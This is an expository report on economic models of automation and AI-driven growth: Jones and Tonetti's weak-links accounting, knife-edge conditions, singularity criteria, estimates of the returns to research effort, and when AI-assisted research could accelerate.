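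TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The gap is the growth of capital productivity (m) minus the growth of labour productivity (h), averaged over tasks. The baseline is the growth of h plus the growth of Z. US government accounts include total factor productivity (TFP) growth and capital's share, but not the gap or the baseline.

To separate them, Jones and Tonetti use an effect described by Aghion and colleagues, in which automation raises output per worker by concentrating people on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect adds at least x/(1−σ) to the growth of output per worker, after an adjustment for changes in labour's share of income. Subtracting this minimum from the growth of output per worker gives an upper limit on the baseline.

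The "at least" depends on the assumption that the tasks firms automate use as much labour as the average remaining human task, or more. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. If firms had automated the tasks that used the least labour, the baseline could be higher and the gap smaller.

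No official statistic measures x, so Jones and Tonetti asked Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list essential tasks in each sector. Each task had to be one that people could do and that the sector already did in 1950. The tool then estimated, roughly decade by decade, what percentage of each task machines did. Averaged, these estimates show the automated share in private business rising from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which corresponds to an x of 1.7% a year.

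For private business, adjusted output per worker grew by 2.3% a year. With σ = 0.3, concentration on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. TFP grew by 1.2%, so machines' extra progress must account for the 1.3 points above the baseline. Since capital received 35% of income, the gap between machines' progress and the baseline must be nearly three times as large, or 3.6 points with unrounded figures. The gap was above 3 points in every sector studied (see table).

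| Sector | Period | Human tasks automated per year | Gap, at least | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped at the start, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
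| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The last column comes from a thought experiment in which machines improve as fast as they really did but do only the tasks that were already automated at the start of the period. Their work becomes so cheap that capital's share of income in private business falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42%. Progress in machines then hardly affects total output. At the measured rates, TFP would have risen by about 12% between 1950 and 2023, whereas it actually more than doubled.

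The losses in the other sectors are smaller partly because most of those series start in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to accumulate. The experiment assumes that inventors would have improved the same machines just as quickly, even with no prospect of using them for new tasks.

These results depend heavily on the answers from Deep Research. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the minimum gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software it becomes negative. The data would no longer show that machines had improved faster than people. Changing σ matters less. With σ = 0.1, the gap is 2.2 points and a halt to automation would have reduced TFP growth by 57%. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to estimate the error in the answers, but this would not reveal a mistake that Deep Research makes every time.

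### Two projections

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, research determines how fast machines improve. The economy spends part of its output on research, and the new ideas raise machines' productivity much more than people's. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output and funds further research. Jones and Tonetti set λ = 1 and β = 3 and assume that people become 0.5% more productive at their tasks each year, a figure they chose by introspection.

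They rank tasks by how hard they are to automate and consider three possibilities for the hardest. Machines may eventually do every task, they may never do about 3% of tasks, or, in the main case, the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it.

If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. The three possibilities produce almost identical paths for the first 75 years. Later, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but eventually falls towards 0.5% if some tasks always need people. Economists could therefore not tell from this century's output data which of these futures the economy was heading for.

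In the other projection, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a gap of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard this as an extreme case. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend, so if the change began now, income would become infinite several years later than projected.

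Weak links delay the singularity even in this simulation, which takes almost 40 years to reach it. A hyperbolic curve with the same initial growth and strength of feedback (B = 1.06) would reach infinity after 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years.

### Changes between versions

In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gap between capital productivity and combined labour and general productivity at 5 points or more. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. By March, they put that share at 87% and the gap at 3 points or more, measured against labour productivity alone instead.

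Jones raised the projections on slides from May. The growth rates marked on the slower path rose from 2.2%, 2.5% and 2.9% to 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0%. On the faster path, projected growth in 2040 rose from 9.6% to 13%.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) published the newest version of *Past Automation and Future AI* in November as a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Neely (2026) reports in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* that, in this version, a tenfold improvement in tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, while a tenfold deterioration immediately cuts output by 68%. The production function gives a 68% loss with σ = 0.2 but only a 39% loss with σ = 0.3, which suggests that Jones and Tonetti have lowered σ to 0.2. A blog post from July also attributes this value to them.

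With σ = 0.2 and the March measurements, the gap in private business would be a little under 3 points, and stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated between 57% and 87% of TFP growth. Reducing σ alone would also lower the projections, but they rose, so other parts of the calibration must have changed too.

Jones now has a financial interest in the subject. He has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to a note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of his review essay.

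### Near-term estimates from affected tasks

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) covers only about ten years and needs no theory of how automation spreads. He multiplies the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks worth 5% of GDP, productivity would rise by 0.75% over a decade, or less than 0.08 points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that his own result is also below 0.1 points a year.

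Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) disputed some of Daron Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That requires total cost savings of about 7% of GDP over the decade, for example from saving 20% on tasks worth 35% of GDP. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each.

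Multiplying the two numbers is accurate for small savings, whatever the value of σ, but it can overstate the gain from large ones. For example, it implies that unlimited productivity in tasks worth 5% of GDP would raise output by 5%, while the weak-links formula gives 2.2% with σ = 0.3. The method also leaves out any effect of AI on research, so it cannot support a forecast for 2060.

Over the next decade or two, the slower projection is closer to these estimates than to explosive growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an early version of the projection in which output is 4% above trend by 2040. Over two decades, that is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

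### Whether AI will automate the last tasks sooner

The blogger Bayesian Investor argues in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that the historical rate of automation is the wrong guide because earlier machines each did one kind of work, while recent AI systems transfer what they learn between tasks. The industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this transfer. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks, such as caring for a confused dementia patient overnight or rewiring a renovated building, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

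Part of this argument follows from the model. Once machines can do every task, human labour no longer limits output, and σ matters only for whatever else is scarce, such as energy. But people still did 19% of tasks in 2023 on Jones and Tonetti's measure. To reduce that to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about 42% of the remaining human tasks every year, 25 times the average rate since 1950 and ten times the rate in the computer industry.

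That comparison cannot rule out a break with the past, but the historical series shows little sign of one. The rate rose markedly in software but slowed slightly after 2000 in private business as a whole. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is a chart by the research group METR, which shows AI completing ever longer tasks. The blogger, not METR, extends the trend from cognitive to physical work, and several of the disputed tasks are physical.

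Capable machines may also take a long time to affect output. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, because they expect AI to affect GDP with long and variable lags. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 contest for them. In the model, firms switch to a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper. Leaving out these lags may make its projections too fast.

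### Whether σ will stay the same

Coey doubts that parameters estimated from the past will hold as AI improves, which is a general problem for structural models. In Jones and Tonetti's projections, one stock of ideas improves all machines together. In practice, a task that holds back the whole economy becomes very expensive, which gives inventors a strong incentive to automate it or find a way to do without it. If they found ways to do without scarce tasks, the economy would behave as if σ were higher.

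When tasks worth 90% of GDP become unlimited, increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the immediate gain from 2.7-fold to 10-fold. Coey also notes that the model excludes people working with AI on the same task, though they often do. If AI made people better at the tasks they kept, labour productivity would grow faster than the assumed 0.5% a year, and the remaining weak links would constrain growth less.

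The measurement of the past uses the same σ, so a forecaster cannot raise it in the projection alone without explaining what has changed. With σ = 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's accounting implies that people's productivity at their tasks and all other sources of TFP growth together declined by at least 0.9% a year from 1950 to 2023. That is hard to believe, which is evidence against such a high σ in the past if their automation rate is right. If the true rate was half as high, they would instead have grown by at most about 0.8% a year, which is quite plausible. The case for a low σ in this accounting therefore depends on the same ChatGPT estimates as the gap.

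## Results that depend on exact parameter values or functional forms

Changing σ or the automation rate shifts Jones and Tonetti's results gradually. Other results in growth theory hold only if a parameter has one exact value, which economists call a knife-edge condition. Any departure from that value turns steady growth into stagnation or a singularity. Critics have used such conditions to argue against both explosive and steady forecasts.

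### The exponent on existing technology

The simplest example is the equation

Ȧ = kA^p

where A is technology, k sets the pace and p measures how strongly existing technology helps to produce more. In the notation of the curve fits, p is 1 + B, so growth is exponential at p = 1 and leads to a singularity at any higher value. If p is below 1, the growth rate, kA^(p−1), falls towards zero as A rises, although A never stops rising.

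Each case in the table starts at A = 1 with growth of 2% a year. The entries show the later level of A, with the growth rate in brackets.

| Years | p = 0.95 | p = 1 | p = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.64 (1.95%) | 1.65 (2%) | 1.66 (2.05%) |
| 50 | 2.65 (1.90%) | 2.72 (2%) | 2.79 (2.11%) |
| 100 | 6.7 (1.82%) | 7.4 (2%) | 8.2 (2.22%) |
| 200 | 38 (1.67%) | 55 (2%) | 87 (2.5%) |
| 500 | 3,300 (1.33%) | 22,000 (2%) | 1.05 million (4%) |
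| 1,000 | 1.05 million (1%) | 485 million (2%) | infinite |

After 50 years, the other two paths are still within 3% of the exponential one. Booms and recessions would hide a gap of that size. Suppose yearly growth varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation of two percentage points. With p = 1.05, the upward trend in the growth rate would take about 290 years to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. With p = 0.95, the downward trend would take about 480 years. Growiec (2010) says in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* that no real-world data will ever reject a small enough departure from p = 1.

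If growth started at 20% a year instead of 2%, every waiting time in the table would be ten times shorter, and the singularity for p = 1.05 would come after 100 years. The exact value of p therefore matters much more for a fast-moving field such as AI software than for the economy as a whole. p is also most uncertain for AI software, since the calibration by Davidson and colleagues puts software research almost exactly at p = 1.

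### Why steady growth needs an exact condition

Models meant to explain steady growth from within usually contain an equation in which some quantity grows in proportion to itself, which means its exponent p is exactly 1. In the AK model that quantity is capital, in models that follow Hirofumi Uzawa and Robert Lucas it is people's skills, and in Paul Romer's it is ideas. Jones (2004) criticised this practice in *Growth and Ideas*, and the argument is now called the linearity critique. These models produce exponential growth only if the exponent is exactly 1, and economists have no prior reason to expect that value.

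Jones's semi-endogenous theory works for any β above zero, because the growth rate λn/β adjusts to β. But it requires the number of researchers to grow at a constant rate n, so the exact condition now applies to population instead of ideas. Jones considered the condition most plausible there, because people reproduce in proportion to their number. Robert Solow doubted this, because birth rates can also depend on population size. United Nations projections also show population growth slowing well before 2100. Davidson puts about 75% probability on population growth ultimately explaining the recent steady growth in income per person, and therefore expects growth to slow this century unless AI prevents it.

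Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that every model of steady exponential growth needs at least one knife-edge condition. His 2010 paper extends the proof to any smooth pattern of growth specified in advance, including S-shaped logistic curves. If a path of the economy satisfies a model's equation exactly, it no longer does once a constant, however tiny, is added to the equation. Every model that produces the pattern therefore has models arbitrarily close to it that do not.

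Growiec also shows that tiny changes can alter the kind of growth, as well as the exact path. Take 2% exponential growth from A = 1 and add a small squared term:

Ȧ = 0.02A + cA²

If c is 0.00002, the new term starts at a thousandth the size of the first, but A becomes infinite after about 345 years. If c is −0.00002, A levels off at 1,000 times its initial value. After a century, both paths are still within 1% of the exponential.

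Growiec suggests that economists could respond by no longer drawing conclusions about the infinite future, no longer using knife-edge conditions to criticise models, or building models up from data on individual firms and people. He does not choose between these responses, because nobody knows whether the divergence would appear in 5 years or in 555. For forecasts to 2100, the first response seems right, because a model can be useful for 75 years even if its behaviour after 1,000 years depends on the twentieth decimal place of a parameter.

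Some economists have tried to weaken the condition. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) point out that research need not be linear at every level of technology, as long as the number of new ideas produced by each extra unit of knowledge approaches a positive constant in the long run. For example, the equation Ȧ = 0.02A + 0.05√A has diminishing returns throughout, but its growth rate falls from 7% at A = 1 towards 2% rather than zero. Many more shapes of curve meet this weaker condition, but a power law must still have p exactly equal to 1, because the constant would be zero for any lower p and infinite for any higher p.

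In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, markets produce steady growth without requiring a parameter to take an exact value. Research has increasing returns, but new firms enter and spread it across more products at the rate that keeps growth constant. The model implies that the number of firms must grow faster than the population, and that banning new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson finds both implications implausible, but the model still makes him think steady growth is somewhat more likely, because some other balancing force might exist.

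### Hammond's objection and the reply

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond used knife-edge conditions to criticise forecasts of explosive growth. In the AK model, output depends on capital raised to a power α. Growth fades if α is slightly below 1 and accelerates towards infinite output if α is slightly above 1. Models predict explosive growth when AI replaces labour, and Hammond calls this result a "trivial consequence" of these dynamics.

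He is right that the result follows from the assumed returns, so the calculation is no evidence that returns will really be that high.

But a range of parameter values can produce explosive growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model with full automation, if natural resources keep a 5% share of income, growth accelerates whenever returns to research effort (r) are above 0.05, and they use 0.32. Hammond expects r to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. This is a stronger objection than the one about knife-edges, although he does not estimate how fast r would fall.

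Growth could even be explosive for decades with r at zero, in which case capital would follow the equation with p = 0.95. Ignoring depreciation, a capital stock that started out growing at 30% a year would still be growing at 20% after 33 years, when it would be about 3,300 times as large. Over such a period, whether p is above or below 1 matters less than the initial growth rate, which depends on how much machines cost and how much people save.

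The main reply is one Davidson had already made in 2021, that steady exponential growth usually depends on a knife-edge condition too, and there is typically no particular reason for the parameter to have the required value. Permanent steady growth requires p to be exactly 1, while a singularity only requires it to be above 1. If economists rejected models because their results were sensitive to parameter values, they would have to reject most models of steady growth before those of explosive growth.

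This defeats the claim that theory makes steady growth the natural long-run outcome, but it is a much weaker objection to a forecast of about 2% growth for the next few decades. After 75 years, growth would be 1.9% at p = 0.95 and 2.2% at p = 1.05, so the forecast only requires p to be close to 1. The reply also gives no reason to expect AI to raise p.

It also doesn't apply to Hammond's own forecast. He thinks productivity rises by roughly constant amounts (p = 0) rather than at a constant exponential rate, and that AI will make those amounts larger. If productivity stands at 100 and the yearly gain rises from 2 to 10, growth jumps from 2% to 10%, then falls to 5% over ten years as productivity doubles. The growth rate falls over time for every p below 1, so small changes in the exponent don't overturn this forecast. The forecast does depend on AI not changing the additive pattern, even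 if machines take over research.

Hammond adds that increasing returns in one business may not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its earnings in better ways of making pizza, but customers eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, which need different ideas. Growth models with many products, such as Peretto's, use this effect to offset increasing returns. In these models, a large research effort can coexist with steady growth, but this depends on new products continuing to divide the research effort as AI expands it.

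Knife-edge conditions therefore give no reason to prefer either forecast. One such assumption in the explosive models does matter over shorter periods. The automation thresholds of Davidson and colleagues are based on an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1. Otherwise, the disagreement is about how large the returns will be after automation.

### Ord's test for a singularity

Ord asks how much depends on the choice of a power law itself. His main equation is the one above, but he writes the exponent as r. In his case of AI systems that do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the exponent is

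p = 1 + λ − β

In this report, r means λ/β, which is different from p. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, p is 1.3 and r is 1.6.

Ord replaces the power law with any function f:

Ȧ = f(A)

Technology increases at the rate f(A), so the time it takes to gain a small amount dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

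If f is always positive, A becomes infinite at t* when the integral is finite and never does when the integral is infinite. For f(A) = kA^p with A₀ = 1, the integral is infinite when p is 1 or less and equals 1/(k(p−1)) when p is above 1, which gives the 1,000 years in the table for p = 1.05.

In Ord's example of a Type I explosion, f(A) = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit. There is no singularity, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A is an exponential of an exponential. Growiec had used the same example in 2010 to correct Solow, who wrote in 1994 that capital would become infinite in finite time if its growth rate rose with its size.

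Ord thinks this equation could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. He admits that duplicated effort or harder-to-find ideas could easily change this relationship. Squaring the logarithm, for example, is enough to restore the singularity.

How unlikely it looks for growth to accelerate without reaching a singularity depends on the family of equations. No power law gives this result, since A log A lies between the power law with p = 1 and those with any larger p. In the family A(log A)^q, growth is faster than exponential for every q above zero but reaches a singularity only if q is above 1, so every q above zero and up to 1 gives acceleration without a singularity.

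Data from a limited period can hardly distinguish these equations. When log A is 20, a 1% increase in A raises Ȧ by 1.05% under both the power law with p = 1.05 and f(A) = kA log A. If growth starts at 2% from that point, after 100 years it is 2.22% under the power law and 2.21% under the other equation. After 1,000 years, A has reached infinity under the power law, while growth under the other equation is 5.4%. Ord concludes that measured returns above 1 are limited evidence for a singularity, and returns below 1 are limited evidence against it, because the integral depends on f at every level that A has yet to reach.

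### The time around the feedback loop

To allow for the time it takes to design a chip or train a model before it can contribute to further research, Ord models research as a series of cycles, and calls the length of one cycle the generation time:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one year in the continuous equation. If growth instead happens in yearly cycles, A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is faster than any exponential, but A is finite after any number of cycles.

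A singularity requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink fast enough for the cycle lengths to have a finite sum. The gains must also add up to infinity. Ord proves that these two conditions are each necessary and together sufficient. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, and there is no singularity even if every cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and a gain of only 1/n per cycle is enough for a singularity.

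Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of AI progress meets both conditions. Computing speed doubles in two years, which makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times sum to four years, at which point computing speed is infinite. If no doubling can take less than a month, computing speed after four years is 64 times its starting level. It then doubles every month, reaching about 260,000 times the starting level after five years. The limit removes the singularity but leaves growth far above 30% a year.

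Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can revise the software tools around it in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest cycles cover only a small part of what improves AI, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the cycles, settle at a much faster exponential rate once they can get no shorter, and level off as the possible improvements run out.

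A power-law model with p above 1 can therefore still describe a period of acceleration, but it gives a date for the singularity only because it treats the cycles as infinitely short. The peak growth rate depends on the shortest possible cycle and the gain from each cycle, and the power law includes neither. Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining, but he doesn't estimate how short those times could become.

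The choice of measure also affects the apparent shape of growth. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking logarithms can make accelerating growth look steady, but it cannot remove a singularity. Some measures can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes on a task becomes infinite when it stops making them, even if it still cannot do many other tasks. A singularity in a measure of AI capability therefore does not imply one in economic output.

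## Estimates of the returns to research effort

Once machines do the research, growth depends heavily on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Economists estimate r from records of how much research people did and how fast technology improved.

### What two growth rates reveal

In the idea production function, steady growth means that technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. With g_A and g_L for the two growth rates,

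r = λ/β = g_A/g_L

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by 5% a year and technology by 1.25%, r is 0.25.

These two numbers are not enough to determine λ and β separately. Both (λ = 1, β = 4) and (λ = 0.5, β = 2) fit them. The predictions of the two versions differ only when the growth rate of effort changes. If effort stopped growing, technology growth would fall to 0.63% after 20 years in the first version and to 0.83% in the second. To estimate the exponents separately, economists need periods in which the growth of research effort sped up or slowed down, but in most fields effort has risen steadily.

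Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report in *Estimating Idea Production* that US research effort and TFP from 1948 to 2014 have a correlation of 0.974. When estimating the two exponents separately, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − ρ², so the 67 yearly observations provide about as much information as three would if the two series were uncorrelated.

The ratio r is enough to forecast whether AI systems working on a fixed stock of computers would accelerate software progress, which requires r above 1, but not how soon. For example, r is 2 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1. If software efficiency initially grew at 20% a year, the model would reach a singularity after 10 years in the first case and 50 in the second.

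### The US economy, crops and chips

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For the whole US economy, it measures research spending as investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. With λ set to 1, the paper's estimate of β is about 3.1, so r is about 0.32.

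The working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) put β at 3.4. In its data, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while TFP growth fell by somewhat less than half, so growth per researcher fell 41-fold.

Computer chips give a very different result. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. After they divided it by wages, it had risen 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. With λ = 1, the two growth rates give

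β = 6.8/35 ≈ 0.2

r = 35/6.8 ≈ 5

Each doubling of transistor density made the next one only about 15% harder. For the economy as a whole, a β of 3.1 means each doubling of TFP makes the next one more than eight times as hard. Chip research needed 18 times as many people because density doubled about 21 times, and demand for computing was strong enough to fund the larger workforce.

The table shows the working paper's estimates for several fields. For firms, the measure of new ideas is growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker over three decades.

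| Field | β, with λ = 1 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Cotton yields | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 at the upper β |
| Listed firms | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |

In one of the two calculations for cotton, research became more productive over time, so β is negative and r has no useful meaning.

The value of r also depends on how technology, A, is measured. If A were the square root of the number of transistors, it would have grown at half the rate and r would be about 2.6. The threshold of 1 is meaningful only when A measures something that increases research effort in the same proportion, such as the amount of work that AI researchers can do on a given computer. An r of 5 for transistor density is therefore not directly comparable with 0.32 for TFP.

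### What counts as research

Counting too few early projects overstates the growth of research effort, which lowers the estimate of r. Bloom and colleagues tested several definitions of research effort for chips. Counting each firm's spending in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors gives an 8-fold rise in effort and an r of about 7. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise and an r of about 2.6, still above 1, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the field's research spending in 1971.

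Leaving out research in other fields can have the opposite effect. Bloom and colleagues argue that ideas from materials science, for example, would make chip research look more productive, so such ideas cannot explain why its productivity fell. This argument supports a positive β but does not establish its exact size. If research in other fields grew faster than research on chips, the total effort behind chips grew by more than 6.8% a year and r is below 5. Bloom and colleagues gave up on a similar estimate for the falling price of light because they could not add up the relevant research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

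Delays between research and its results matter less if research effort grows at a steady rate. If ideas take five years to raise productivity, today's productivity growth depends on the effort of five years ago, which was growing at the same rate as effort is now. But if effort has recently accelerated, the extra effort has not yet raised productivity, and dividing current productivity growth by current effort growth underestimates r.

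Dividing spending by wages partly corrects for changes in the quality of researchers, because less talented recruits usually earn less. But the average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college, so average graduate pay may have risen more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant ability. Dividing by average graduate pay would then overstate the growth in effort. Bloom and colleagues found similar results when they divided by GDP per person instead. They also repeated the analysis with λ = 0.75 to allow for duplicated work. For chips, this lowers β to about 0.15 but leaves r at 5, because the ratio of the growth rates is the same.

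### What counts as an idea

TFP growth includes changes unrelated to research. US TFP grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. If 0.4 points of that TFP growth came from moving workers and capital to better uses, r would be 0.20. Estimates for other countries can be even less certain. According to Erdil and colleagues, two estimates of Chinese TFP growth after 1978 are 3.6% a year and about zero, because they use different figures for real GDP.

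Many older studies count patents instead. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of λ between 0.1 and 0.85, and of the exponent on existing ideas, 1 − β, between 0.02 and 1.44, which puts β between −0.44 and 0.98, far below 3.1. Estimates based on patents and on TFP can differ without either being wrong, since inventors may find it easy to produce more patents while each one adds less to productivity, which is what matters for a growth forecast.

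Even with TFP, the link to research effort is statistically weak. Erdil and colleagues fitted the idea production function to the US series with random shocks included. They estimated λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5, and r at 0.25. They could not reject λ = 0 at conventional significance levels (p = 0.13), and if λ were 0, research effort as Bloom and colleagues measure it would have had no effect on TFP. The estimate of r is fairly precise if one assumes that λ is positive, with a standard error of only 0.06, but that assumption has to rest on other evidence.

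### Whether ideas have become harder to find

Research spending has risen much faster than productivity, and few critics dispute this. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a What's New Under the Sun review of studies of individual fields and whole economies, starts from this pattern. Critics disagree about the cause. For example, the forum post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts that research effort has outpaced growth but rejects the explanation that ideas themselves have become scarcer.

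In growth models with many products, research on each product can stay as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues tested this by studying individual crops, chips and firms. Research productivity declined in more than 85% of the firms in their sample, by about 10% a year on average. That is strong evidence against constant research productivity within products, although sales and employment are crude measures of a firm's new ideas. Bloom and colleagues concede that research that creates entirely new products could still be as productive as before, if the number of people doing it had not grown.

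Firms may also do more research to defend their market position, or suffer from cuts in basic research. In either case, the estimated β would be positive even if useful ideas were no harder to find. A policy that redirected research could then raise r, but it could do little about a real shortage of ideas.

Research does not always get harder. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, but by 2006 the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial had fallen from more than eight to just over one. A single β for a whole field averages over such periods, so the estimate depends on the dates chosen.

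### Chess engines and other software

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has unusually detailed records. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day from 2013 to 2024. They measured technology by how much less computation the program needed to play equally well, counting about 100 points on the Elo rating scale as a doubling of efficiency.

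The number of tests fluctuated enough to estimate λ and β separately. The estimate of λ is 0.39, which differs significantly from zero (p = 0.004). β is 0.48, and r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing efficiency growth (55% a year) by testing growth (23%) would have given an r of 2.4, but that assumes efficiency could keep growing at 55%. With the fitted exponents, 23% growth in testing could sustain only 19% growth in efficiency.

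This estimate is the best evidence for any single kind of software, but it is just over one standard error below 1, so it does not settle whether r is above 1. Developers may also have run more tests when improvements looked promising, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one measure of progress per field, over periods of 4 to 21 years. They measured research effort by the number of authors who published in the field, and combined the data with a broad prior distribution for each parameter.

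| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic problem (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but the prior already had a median of 1, and one observation per field cannot show whether the model fits.

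Counting only authors also leaves out the computing power used for experiments. In computer vision, efficiency grew by about 92% a year and the number of authors by about 64%, which gives an r of 1.4. If computing power for experiments had tripled every year and accounted for half of research effort, effort would have grown by about 87% a year and r would be 1.1.

### Whether AI researchers would need more computers

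If the elasticity of substitution σ between researchers and computing power is below 1, a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit how much extra AI researchers could add to research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, with inconclusive results. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get larger as models do. If they do, a laboratory with a fixed stock of computers could run fewer useful experiments each year, however many AI researchers it had. Ho and Whitfill (2025) also discuss this possible bottleneck and call for experiments to inform the debate over a software intelligence explosion.

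Experiments already use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

They also cite Eth and Davidson (2025) and the 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues as evidence that progress in AI software would not accelerate if research effort stayed constant. β is above zero in this field too, so any acceleration has to come from AI adding to research effort.

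### When better AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their test for it is whether the total elasticity is above 1. The total elasticity is the percentage by which the yearly gain in software efficiency rises when efficiency itself rises by 1%, counting every route by which efficiency affects that gain.

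In their basic model there are two routes. The first is the effect of existing ideas on finding new ones, with elasticity 1 − β. The second goes through AI capabilities. A 1% rise in efficiency raises capabilities by v%, each 1% of capabilities raises research effort by u%, and each 1% of effort raises the yearly gain by λ%. The elasticities along this route multiply, so the condition is

(1 − β) + λ·u·v > 1

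or, after subtracting 1 − β and dividing by β,

r·u·v > 1

Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this condition.

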